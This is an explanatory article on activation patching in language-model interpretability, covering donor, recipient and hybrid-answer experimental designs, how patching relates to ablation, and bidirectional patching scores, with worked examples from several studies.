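# Crossed overwrites and interchange interventions: testing whether a patched activation carries specific information

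## What a patch does, and why a changed output is ambiguous

Activation patching is a technique for finding out how a neural network produces its output. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and writes them over the corresponding numbers while the network processes a different input. If the output changes, the overwritten numbers had some effect on it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, and researchers in that field apply it mostly to language models. They often want to show that the numbers carry one specific piece of information, such as which landmark a sentence is about, which is a stronger claim than that the numbers affect the output. But an overwrite can also change the output by disrupting the computation, and much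 of the work in designing a patching experiment goes into ruling that out.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for the single word "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector. Each layer has two components. Attention, which runs as several parallel "heads", brings in information from other token positions, though never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both components add their results to the vector that is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual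 Associations in GPT*, write the rule as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. The running sum at one position is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

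An activation is the vector the model computes at one site while processing an input. A site is a particular layer, token position and component, such as the residual stream or the output of one attention head.

The equation also shows which activations an overwrite can affect. Replacing $h_i^{(l)}$ leaves earlier layers and positions before $i$ unchanged. The change spreads to later layers at position $i$, and to any later position that attends to position $i$. The other positions still hold what the model computed from the original text, and later layers can still use that information.

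### Three forward passes

A patching experiment needs three forward passes, each a single run of the model over one input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two landmarks.

1. In the donor run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The experimenter saves the activation at the chosen site, for example the residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name in a middle layer.
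2. In the recipient run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The experimenter records the output probabilities.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, the experimenter writes the donor's activation over the recipient's own and lets the rest of the computation continue.

The two prompts should differ in the landmark and in as little else as possible, since a patch can only reveal parts of the model that process the two prompts differently. The positions also have to correspond. Zhang and Nanda swap in only names with the same number of tokens. If the lengths differ, the experimenter has to decide which positions to match, and the last token of each name is a natural choice.

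Terminology varies between papers, and "source" can mean either side of the patch. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models carry out conditional rules in a prompt, uses "donor" but calls the recipient the "base". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the donor the "source" and the recipient the "destination". In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), the "source" is the recipient. The terms "donor" and "recipient" make the direction of the copy clear.

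### Three readings of the result

Suppose the experimenter has run all three passes and looks at the patched output. Three readings compete to explain it.

On one reading, the activation carries the value "the landmark is the Eiffel Tower", and later layers used that value to compute the tower's location.

The overwrite may also have damaged the computation. The donor's vector was computed alongside the donor's other activations, and combining it with the recipient's may create a state the model never produces on its own. In that case, the model becomes less likely to output "Rome" without shifting toward any other particular answer.

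The site may also be unused, meaning that nothing later in the network depends on this activation for this task. In that case, the patch leaves the output roughly unchanged.

The probabilities in the following table are invented to show what each reading predicts.

| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, no patch | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Donor, no patch | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
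| Patched, activation carries the value | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Patched, overwrite did damage | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Patched, site unused | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

On its own, a fall in the probability of "Rome" from 0.80 to 0.20 rules out only the possibility that the model doesn't use the site. The fall is the same size whether the model now computes with the Eiffel Tower or has broken down. Comparing the two answers with each other can also mislead. In the damaged run, the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" drop from 40 to 1 to 4 to 1, which looks like movement towards the donor even though "Paris" remains very unlikely. To avoid this mistake, *Test, then Route* counts a change of answer only if the two candidate answers together hold at least 0.30 of the probability. The damaged run in the table would not count, because its two answers hold only 0.25.

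*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) states the damage reading as an explicit null hypothesis, in which the patch destroys the computation and leaves every candidate answer equally likely. The donor's answer should then appear no more often than any other wrong answer. The number of candidates matters because if "Rome" and "Paris" were the only two, a model guessing at random would give the donor's answer half the time.

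*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a check that shows this ambiguity in practice. It covered about 65,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, all of which had led the model to the correct final answer to a school mathematics problem. When the experimenters replaced the copied vector with a random one of the same length, roughly a fifth of the patches still produced the correct answer. Most of the effect therefore depended on what the vector contained. But that fifth worked without the vector's original content, and the original results did not distinguish those patches from the rest. A patch can also deliver a value and harm the computation at the same time.

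An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Lincroft and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. It is also possible that later layers overwrote the patched value. *Gathered, Not Admitted* patched only the last tokens, so later layers still had access to the passage that determined the recipient's own value. A donor value patched in at layer 33 was gone when measured in a fixed band of later layers. About half of it survived when patched in at layer 36, and survival levelled off at its maximum for patches from layer 39 on. Patching only at layer 33 would have made the site look unused.

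Even a clean change to "Paris" is ambiguous. "Paris" is the donor's finished answer, but it is also what the model should output if the patch changed only the landmark and the model then worked out the location itself. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) points out that a design with only two values cannot distinguish copying an answer from computing one, because that requires inputs that allow a distinct hybrid answer.

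### Why ablation does not settle the matter

Ablation is an older and simpler experiment that removes the information at a site without supplying a specific value in its place. The experimenter overwrites the activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or noise. If the answer disappears, the model depended on something at that site.

Ablation doesn't show which information in the activation the model needed. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations behind "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement concerns a location. Ablation removes all of them, so the model stops answering "Rome" whichever fact it was relying on. By patching in activations from a donor prompt, the experimenter can choose which fact to change. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark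 and keep the language, while activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt change the language and keep the landmark.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a minimal example of the difference between deleting a component's information and replacing it. A classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies entirely on one component to choose the label. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. If an experimenter deletes the information in the component, the model should ideally output (0.5, 0.5). If the experimenter instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model puts probability 1 on the wrong label. An ideal ablation therefore has the same effect on the output as a patch that only damages the computation, so an ablation that lowers "Rome" by as much as the patch did cannot show that the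 patch delivered any information.

*Represented Is Not Computed* uses both ablation and patching on the same part of a model. The model's input contains three quantities, N, B and D, and ablations showed that the output was most sensitive to an early attention route from one digit of D to the output positions. Because ablation can put a model into an unnatural state, the experimenters then patched the route with activations from donor runs. The answer changed to the donor's only when the donor differed in D, not when it differed in N or B. This is evidence that the route carries information about D specifically, which the ablations could not have provided.

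*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-block model, that a site can carry a value without being necessary to the model, so ablation can't reliably cross-check a patching result. Let carrier $i$ be an internal quantity with value $\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$ and weight $\beta_i$ in the output. The effect of patching it from donor $x_A$ into recipient $x_B$ depends on $\beta_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the carrier's values in the two runs. The effect of ablating it depends on $\beta_i\alpha_i(x_B)$, the carrier's own contribution in the recipient run, and neither quantity bounds the other.

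Suppose three carriers each add 1 to the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" in the recipient run, and each adds −3 in the donor run. Patching one of them gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the answer flips to "Paris". Ablating one gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the answer stays "Rome". Each carrier therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Now suppose another carrier marks the sentence as a question about location and has the same value in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, but ablating it may destroy the answer.

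Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little until an experimenter disables another head. They then make up for part of what was lost, about 70 per cent by one estimate the paper cites. An ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the site.

### Where the method came from

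Patching entered language-model research from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this difference passed through a particular neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes under "man", which is a patch, though not under that name. Their measure was already ambiguous, because the ratio of "he" to "she" rises both when "he" gains probability and when "she" loses it. An overwrite that cut "she" to 3.1 per cent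 and left "he" unchanged would have raised the ratio about sevenfold.

In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention, which pairs each patch with a prediction about the output, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wrote a short algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with a single internal variable recording which of two words is more general. They then looked for a site in BERT, an earlier transformer model, that played the same role as that variable. Swapping activations at such a site between two examples should reverse the output if the examples have different values of the variable, and leave it unchanged otherwise. After about 7 million swaps at the most promising site, they found four subsets of their 2,678 examples in which every swap had the predicted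 effect. The largest contained 98 examples, which is a modest share of the total, but such subsets would almost never arise by chance.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, extended the idea to algorithms with several variables and grounded it in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one site holds the sum of the first two. The recipient input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the patched network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The recipient's own answer is 6 and the donor's is 15, so an output of 12 would be unlikely if the patch had merely disrupted the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce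 the predicted output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define it formally in *Causal Abstraction*.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a different method, called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, ran it again with strong random noise added to the subject tokens, and then restored single activations from the clean run to see which ones recovered the correct answer. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. The donor and recipient start from the same prompt, and the recipient, damaged before the patch, has no competing answer of its own.

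"Activation patching" has since become the common name for all of these. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as synonyms for it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) classes it as a form of ablation, "resample ablation", though it notes that patching generally means editing an activation to some other value and ablation means deleting it. Experiments that share the name can give different results. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher when they added noise to the subject than when they swapped it for another real name. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally reach and breaks its internal mechanisms, though they call their evidence for this tentative. They recommend swapping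 in real names.

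## Choosing inputs so that each explanation predicts a different answer

In the landmark experiment, a patched answer of "Paris" could come from a transferred landmark or from a copied answer. Both explanations predict the same word, so better scoring can't distinguish them, and the experimenter has to choose different prompts.

Let the correct answer to an input be $f(v, c)$, where $v$ is the variable that the activation supposedly carries and $c$ is everything else in the input that the answer depends on. The recipient has the values $v_R$ and $c_R$, and the donor has $v_D$ and $c_D$. Three answers then matter:

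$$X = f(v_R, c_R), \qquad Y = f(v_D, c_D), \qquad Z = f(v_D, c_R)$$

X is the recipient answer, which the model should still give if the patch has no effect. Y is the donor answer, which the model should give if the patch carried a finished answer. Z is the hybrid answer, which the model should give if the patch changed only the tested variable and the model computed the rest from the recipient's input.

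In the landmark prompts, $c$ is the same for the donor and the recipient, so Y equals Z. Y and Z can differ only if the donor differs from the recipient in both the tested variable and something else that the answer depends on. For example, the recipient could be "Name the country. The Colosseum is in" and the donor "Name the city. The Eiffel Tower is in". Then X is "Italy", Y is "Paris" and Z is "France". The usual advice to change as little as possible between two prompts therefore needs an exception for this second difference.

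### The football example

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu applied the three-answer design to small language models they built for the purpose. Each input describes a world of four objects, four people and four places, and states who holds each object and where each person is. The answer to "Where is the football?" depends on who holds the football and where that person is.

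The model keeps these facts in separate memories. For this question, the source module reads only who holds what, while the receiver module reads only who is where and gives the answer. The layout suits a patching experiment because the modules can exchange information only through a shared message, the broadcast. He and Wu chose it to test Global Workspace Theory, a theory of consciousness in which a shared workspace broadcasts information to specialised processes.

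| World | Who holds the football | Where Jeff is | Where Bill is | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | room | hospital | room (X) |
| Donor | Bill | not relevant | kitchen | kitchen (Y) |
| Hybrid | Bill | room | hospital | hospital (Z) |

The experimenters ran the model on the recipient world and replaced the source's message with the one from the donor run. If the receiver does not use the message, the model still answers "room". If the message contains the donor's finished answer and the receiver passes it on, the model answers "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiver looks him up in its own memory, the model answers "hospital", which is correct for neither input. He and Wu call passing on the answer "relay" and looking it up "recombination", or more plainly, "copying" and "recombining".

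The example works only if the donor world puts Bill somewhere other than the hospital or the room. If he were in the hospital in both worlds, copying and recombining would both give "hospital". Copying would give the same answer as ignoring the patch if the donor world put him in the room.

### Models that copy and models that recombine

Before relying on the design, He and Wu tested it on four small networks whose wiring determined which module computed the answer. In the two copying networks, the output stage received only the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer and send it. In the two recombining networks, the source sent information about the person, and the receiver looked that person up. All four networks answered all 1,024 test questions correctly. Shutting off the channel left the copying networks with at most 62 correct answers and the recombining networks with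 at most 269. The patch changed every output in all four networks. These results don't show which module computed the answer, but the new answers after patching do. The copying networks gave the donor answer in all 1,024 cases, and the recombining networks gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024.

Those networks could compute the answer in only one way. A harder test used two models with the same architecture, in which the source could read both memories and so could find the answer alone. For one model, the experimenters scrambled the receiver's copy of the answer facts throughout training, so that only the source could compute the answer. The control trained on intact records. At test time both models had intact records, and they answered 511 and 512 of 512 questions correctly. After the three-answer patch, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor answer in 511 of 512 cases, while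 the control gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

On another 512 recipients, He and Wu compared this patch with a standard one. The standard patch's donor differed only in the source's facts, so Y equaled Z.

| Outputs out of 512 | Trained on scrambled records | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no patch | 512 | 510 |
| Correct, broadcast set to zero | 90 | 119 |
| Two-answer donor: donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
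| Three-answer donor: donor answer (Y) | 512 | 0 |
| Three-answer donor: hybrid answer (Z) | 0 | 512 |

The standard patch succeeded perfectly on both models, so an experimenter who took that as evidence of recombining would have been wrong about one of them. He and Wu also checked the verdicts without changing any activation, by altering one module's records at test time. The first model's output followed the source's altered records in 1,168 of 1,171 trials, and the control's output followed the receiver's in all 1,171.

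An experimenter could not have predicted from the architecture alone whether a model would copy or recombine. Scrambling the receiver's records on only a quarter of the training examples was enough to make all four trained models mostly copy, giving the donor answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. But when nothing in training favoured copying, models in which one module could read both memories still recombined about 97 per cent of the time.

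The remaining outcome, an ignored patch, occurred in two models of a different design, in which one module read all the records and the output stage had access to the workspace. Both models answered every test question. Replacing the broadcast that the modules received with a donor's in every round of computation changed none of 2,048 outputs, because the module that read the records had found both facts by itself.

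### The main result and its errors

The study's four main models have 6.9 million parameters each and keep the two memories separate. Training used only the final answers and set no target for the content of the broadcast. He and Wu patched one message in each of 2,048 cases.

| Output | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient answer (X) | 2,006 | 15 |
| Donor answer (Y) | 17 | 20 |
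| Hybrid answer (Z) | 9 | 1,990 |
| Anything else | 16 | 23 |

The hybrid answer rose from 0.4 to 97.2 per cent of outputs. This is strong evidence that the receiver combines the message with its own memory. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that could do either would copy or recombine, because the source in these models has no direct access to the location records and would have had trouble sending a finished answer. The models whose source could read everything are a better test of this.

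At least 31 of the 58 misses are errors that the model also makes without a patch. He and Wu gave each model the hybrid world as a normal input, and its answer matched the patched output in 2,021 cases. At most 1,990 of those answers can be correct for the hybrid world, so at least 31 are errors.

This comparison matters more for a model that is bad at the task. Four versions with less training answered 64 to 75 per cent of the two-fact questions in new worlds correctly, and the patch gave the hybrid answer in 61 to 73 per cent of cases. In at least 537 of the 677 cases where it did not, the patched answer matched the wrong answer that the model gives for the hybrid world without a patch. This suggests that most of the misses came from the model's errors on the task, not from the patch failing to deliver its content.

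A stricter variant used three receivers. One had information about people's locations, another about their colours, and the third about their access rights, so a single message about who held an object should produce a different hybrid answer at each receiver. All three gave the right hybrid answer in 84 per cent of 1,024 cases, against 3 per cent without the patch, and the three outputs never all matched the donor's.

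### How the message changes the answer

A hybrid answer shows that the receiver used the message, but not how. To read from its memory, the receiver computes queries, vectors that determine which record it reads. The new message could change the answer by redirecting these queries from Jeff's record to Bill's, or through its direct input to the receiver's internal state. He and Wu separated the two routes with two interventions on the queries.

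The restoration test kept the patched message but put back the queries that the receiver had formed in the unpatched run. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the direct route was still open. The installation test kept the recipient's own message and inserted only the queries that the patch had produced. The output matched the patched run's in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Both results held in 2,013 of the 2,015 cases in which the patch had changed the output.

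Restoration alone would not have been enough. Let $b$ be 1 when the patched message is present and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be 1 when the redirected queries are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hybrid answer appears only when $bq = 1$. Restoring the original queries would remove the hybrid answer, even though the redirected queries could not have produced it alone. Installation sets $b = 0$ and $q = 1$, so it would not produce the hybrid answer, which would reveal the dependence on both.

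The queries also specify a particular person. For 586 cases, the experimenters found a second donor in which someone else, Cara in their example, held the football. When they installed only the queries from that patch, the output was Cara's location in the recipient world in 572 cases, compared with 2 when they changed nothing. If the queries only disrupted the reading of Jeff's record, they would not select Cara's so reliably. In the copying model from the matched pair, by contrast, restoring the receiver's queries recovered none of the original outputs. That fits a message that already contains the answer, since the receiver has nothing to look up.

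### When the information has another route

In the main models, the broadcast is the only path between the memories. A site in a pretrained transformer is rarely the only path, so He and Wu trained two models with a second, learned connection between the readers. They set the broadcast to zero on half of the training examples so that the models could do the task through either route.

These models used the broadcast even though they did almost as well when it was zeroed. Zeroing it at test time reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6, out of 512 cases each. But patching one message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, while noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. The ablation result also depended on the method: replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated input caused larger drops of 96 and 84 correct answers, probably because training had made the models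 robust to zeros in particular.

The effect was smaller in Alibaba's open pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answers a question about who owns something by generating a name. The next turn shows a table of names and locker codes and asks for the code for that name. The experimenters replaced the activation of the generated name at layer 4 with the one from a donor conversation. If the model looks up the donor conversation's name in the recipient conversation's table, it should give a code that is correct in neither conversation.

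Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. The donor's own code appeared 11 times, up from 5, so copying explains little of the change. About 45 per cent of the outputs were still not the hybrid answer, partly because the model answered only 100 of the 128 cases correctly without any patch, and partly because it had other sources for the name. It still got 69 right when the experimenters averaged away what later tokens could read from the name token at every layer.

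Where the patch did change the output, the mechanism resembled the one in the small models. The attention pattern at the answer position, which determines how much the model reads from each earlier token, is the counterpart of the receiver's queries. Restoring the original pattern in layers 20 to 27 brought back the original answer in 71 of the 72 cases where the patch had changed it. Installing only the patched pattern reproduced the new answer in 71 of 72.

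### Variables and finished answers at different layers

He and Wu took the idea of a separate hybrid answer from earlier work on pretrained language models. According to that work, the same token position in a transformer can hold a variable at one layer and the finished answer a few layers later. Whether a patch copies or recombines then depends on the layer.

The request patching experiments in *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) use inputs for which each explanation predicts a different answer. The paper treats a retrieval task as a request $R$ applied to a context $C$, such as a question about a story, with $R(C)$ as the answer. The donor combines $R_1$ with $C_1$, the recipient combines $R_2$ with $C_2$, and the experimenters copy the residual stream at the last token position from the donor to the recipient. If the patch has no effect, the model should answer $R_2(C_2)$.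 If the patch transfers the donor's answer, the model should answer $R_1(C_1)$. If the patch transfers the donor's request, the model should answer $R_1(C_2)$. For example, if the donor asks which city a story is set in and the recipient asks for the main character's name, $R_1(C_2)$ is the city in the recipient's story.

Patches at early layers left the recipient answer in place, patches at middle layers produced the hybrid answer, and patches at late layers produced the donor answer. The last position therefore seems to hold first the request and then the retrieved answer. The experiments covered 18 open models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks from six domains. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the patched model kept 70 per cent of the probability it normally assigned to the correct answer.

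In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of transition and identified more precisely what the earlier layers carry. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob pours beer, Carla then pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's container, the recipient answer is "coffee". The donor story puts Carla first and replaces both drinks with new ones, so its answer is "tea".

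The experimenters patched the last token of the prompt, a colon, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. From layer 56 on, the patched model output "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the position held the finished answer. Between layers 34 and 52 it output "beer", which is the answer to neither story. At these layers the activation apparently carries a pointer to the drink that came first, which is tea in the donor story and beer in the recipient story. The experimenters use the term "lookback" for storing a pointer and following it later.

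Another patch tested how the model links characters to drinks. The donor told the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order. The experimenters swapped activations between matching words, so "beer" received the activation of "beer" from the donor. This should have changed only the information about order and which character belonged to which drink. The correct answer to both stories is "coffee", so X equals Y, and the patch could not distinguish copying from ignoring. It could still test recombining, which predicts "beer". The outputs agreed with that prediction best at layers 33 to 38.

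The hybrid prediction can also depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Another patch swapped the activations of the character and object names, from which the model derives both the pointer and the label it must match. If both change together, they still match, and the answer should stay "coffee". Prakash and colleagues therefore froze the activations at the drink words, which hold the labels, so that only the pointer would change. The model then answered "beer" when they patched layers 20 to 34. Without the freeze, the patch did not have this effect, which would have wrongly suggested that the model does not use the patched activations.

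A test can have more than one hybrid answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested three accounts of how a model finds an item in a list, using a donor that made each account predict a different word. In the recipient prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The patch again replaces the activation at the last token.

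| What the patched activation carries | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |
| The position of the answer in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word itself (pie) | pie |

Earlier studies of two or three pairs had supported the position account. With lists of 20 groups, however, position explained nearly all outputs at the two ends of the list but only about 20 per cent in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. Some outputs matched none of the predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept these in a separate category instead of discarding them as noise, which revealed that they clustered around the predicted position. This suggests that the position signal is still present in the middle of a list but blurred.

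One ambiguity remained in this design because "pie" is both the pointer account's prediction and the donor answer, so Y equals Z for that mechanism. The experimenters changed the donor so that Ann loved cod, a word that appears nowhere in the recipient prompt. A copied answer should still give "cod", while a pointer would have nothing to point to. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The second result rules out a general tendency to avoid words that are absent from the prompt.

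### Selecting and recording the cases

Experimenters should select cases based on the task, before seeing the patched outputs. He and Wu computed X, Y and Z from the written facts and kept a case only if all three differed. They fixed the test cases, the patch site and the scoring before evaluating the main models, and they counted every selected case, including those the models got wrong without a patch. Selecting cases after seeing the patched outputs makes it easy to discard failures, for instance by saying that the patch "didn't take".

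The request-patching study also required every request in the task to make sense with every context. If the donor's request is for a character's profession and the recipient's story doesn't mention one, no hybrid answer exists.

The model also has to be able to do the task. Prakash and colleagues used only cases that the model answered correctly, and Variengien and Winsor required an accuracy above 70 per cent. This screening uses the unpatched runs, so it does not select for successful patches, but it limits the conclusion to inputs the model can handle. Both the donor and recipient prompts need this check. If the model answers the donor prompt wrongly, a copying model will reproduce that wrong answer, and a score that counts only Y will miss it.

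He and Wu handled such errors by rescoring against the model's actual answer to the donor input. In 1,994 of the main models' changed cases, that answer differed from both the unpatched output and the hybrid answer. In those cases, the patched output matched the donor answer 12 times and the hybrid answer 1,969 times. Running the hybrid input without a patch is just as useful, since it gives the output to expect from a perfect transfer.

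Aligning the prompts takes more care here than in a two-answer experiment because the donor now differs in at least two ways. Names and objects of equal token length still keep the positions matched. When lengths differ, patching a shared position such as the final colon avoids part of the problem. Facts should also come in the same order unless order is the variable under test. In He and Wu's less trained models, patching from a donor with the recipient's facts in a different order changed 13 to 32 of 128 outputs. The reader favoured later records, so the patch had transferred an unintended difference in the order of the facts.

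The three answers must also differ in whatever part of the output the experimenter scores. A score based on the first token would probably not distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi". Variengien and Winsor used single-token answers. He and Wu required an exact match of the complete answer.

The results should give the number of recipient answers, donor answers, hybrid answers and other outputs, both with and without the patch. The unpatched count of hybrid answers matters because a model that makes many mistakes will sometimes give the hybrid answer by accident, as He and Wu's less trained models did in 5 to 13 per cent of cases. The full counts also show when a model does not fit a single label. One of the models trained with a quarter of its records scrambled gave 433 donor answers, 39 hybrid answers and 40 other outputs in 512 cases. It mostly copied, but reporting only the donor answers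 would have hidden the cases in which it apparently recombined.

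## Patching in both directions between two runs

The landmark prompts don't allow a distinct hybrid answer, but an experimenter can still learn more from such a pair by patching in both directions, copying the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run and vice versa. Most papers call this bidirectional patching or state swapping. The name "crossed overwrites" refers to combining each run's activation with the other run's context.

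### Four runs and one score

Run A is the one about the Eiffel Tower, and run B is the one about the Colosseum. The two unpatched runs and the two patched ones fill a two-by-two table. The logit difference $L$ is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". In $L_{ij}$, run $i$ supplies the context, meaning everything except the patched activation, and run $j$ supplies the activation.

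| | Activation from A | Activation from B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining context from A | $L_{AA}$ (run A, no patch) | $L_{AB}$ |
| Remaining context from B | $L_{BA}$ | $L_{BB}$ (run B, no patch) |

If the output depends only on the activation, the two entries in each column are equal. If it depends only on the context, the two entries in each row are equal.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the unpatched runs give $L_{AA} = +4$ and $L_{BB} = -4$. Suppose also that the overwrite carries no usable information and damages the computation, so the model defaults to a mild preference for "Paris", perhaps because the word is more common. Both crossed runs then end at +2.

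Experimenters often report normalised recovery, the share of the distance from the recipient's score to the donor's score that the patch covers. For A's activation in run B it is

$$r_1 = \frac{L_{BA} - L_{BB}}{L_{AA} - L_{BB}} = \frac{2 + 4}{8} = 0.75$$

and for B's activation in run A it is

$$r_2 = \frac{L_{AA} - L_{AB}}{L_{AA} - L_{BB}} = \frac{4 - 2}{8} = 0.25.$$

An experimenter who patched only from A into B would see the answer change from "Rome" to "Paris" with a recovery of 0.75, and would probably report a successful transfer. Patching from B into A as well shows that the model outputs "Paris" whichever activation it receives.

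Adding the two recoveries and subtracting 1 gives a crossed score:

$$T = r_1 + r_2 - 1 = \frac{L_{BA} - L_{AB}}{L_{AA} - L_{BB}}$$

The two numerators add up to $(L_{AA} - L_{BB}) + (L_{BA} - L_{AB})$, which gives the right-hand side. The score therefore compares the gap between the crossed runs with the gap between the unpatched runs, and it is positive when the output follows the activation.

| Case | $L_{BA}$ | $L_{AB}$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $T$ |
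|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output fully tracks the donor | +4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal damage | +2 | +2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Site carries half the signal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Site unused | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the half-signal case, the site contributes +2 or −2 depending on the landmark, and other routes contribute the same amount. After a patch, the two contributions cancel. If the contributions are additive and the site carries a share $p$ of the difference between the runs, both recoveries equal $p$ and $T = 2p - 1$. A site with a quarter of the signal scores −0.5, so a negative score doesn't mean that the site carries nothing. Partial carriers are a realistic case, since He and Wu's models had two routes between their readers.

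The unequal recoveries in the damage row suggest that something other than a partial transfer took place. But a damaged model with no preference between the two cities would put both crossed runs at 0, exactly matching the half-signal row, and no calculation on these four numbers could then separate the two explanations. Unequal damage can also produce a positive score without any transfer. If it left the crossed runs at $L_{BA} = +2$ and $L_{AB} = 0$, the score would be 0.25, so a small positive score is weak evidence of transfer. Crossing two answers can't settle these cases, so the experimenter needs other evidence, such as hybrid answers, the probability of the remaining tokens, or more donors.

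### Noising and denoising

Many papers call one prompt clean, because the model shows the behaviour of interest on it, and the other corrupted. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret successful denoising as evidence that the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and successful noising as evidence that it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that neither result implies the other.

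For two landmark prompts, the labels "denoising" and "noising" are arbitrary. Copying A's activation into run B is denoising if the behaviour of interest is answering "Paris", and noising if it is answering "Rome". The labels matter more when the corrupted prompt has no correct answer, for example because it consists of random words.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why patching in the two directions can give different results. In both, components P and Q feed a third component, which determines the output. If the third component works like an AND gate, it produces the clean answer only when P and Q both have their clean values. Denoising P alone then has no effect because Q is still corrupted, but noising P alone breaks the behaviour. If the third component works like an OR gate, one clean input is enough, so denoising P restores the behaviour and noising P has no effect.

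Measured on the scale used in the landmark example, with A as the clean run, the AND gate gives $r_1 = 0$ and $r_2 = 1$, and the OR gate gives $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$. The crossed score is 0 in both cases, although P affects the output of both circuits. Papers should therefore report the two recoveries separately, along with any score that combines them.

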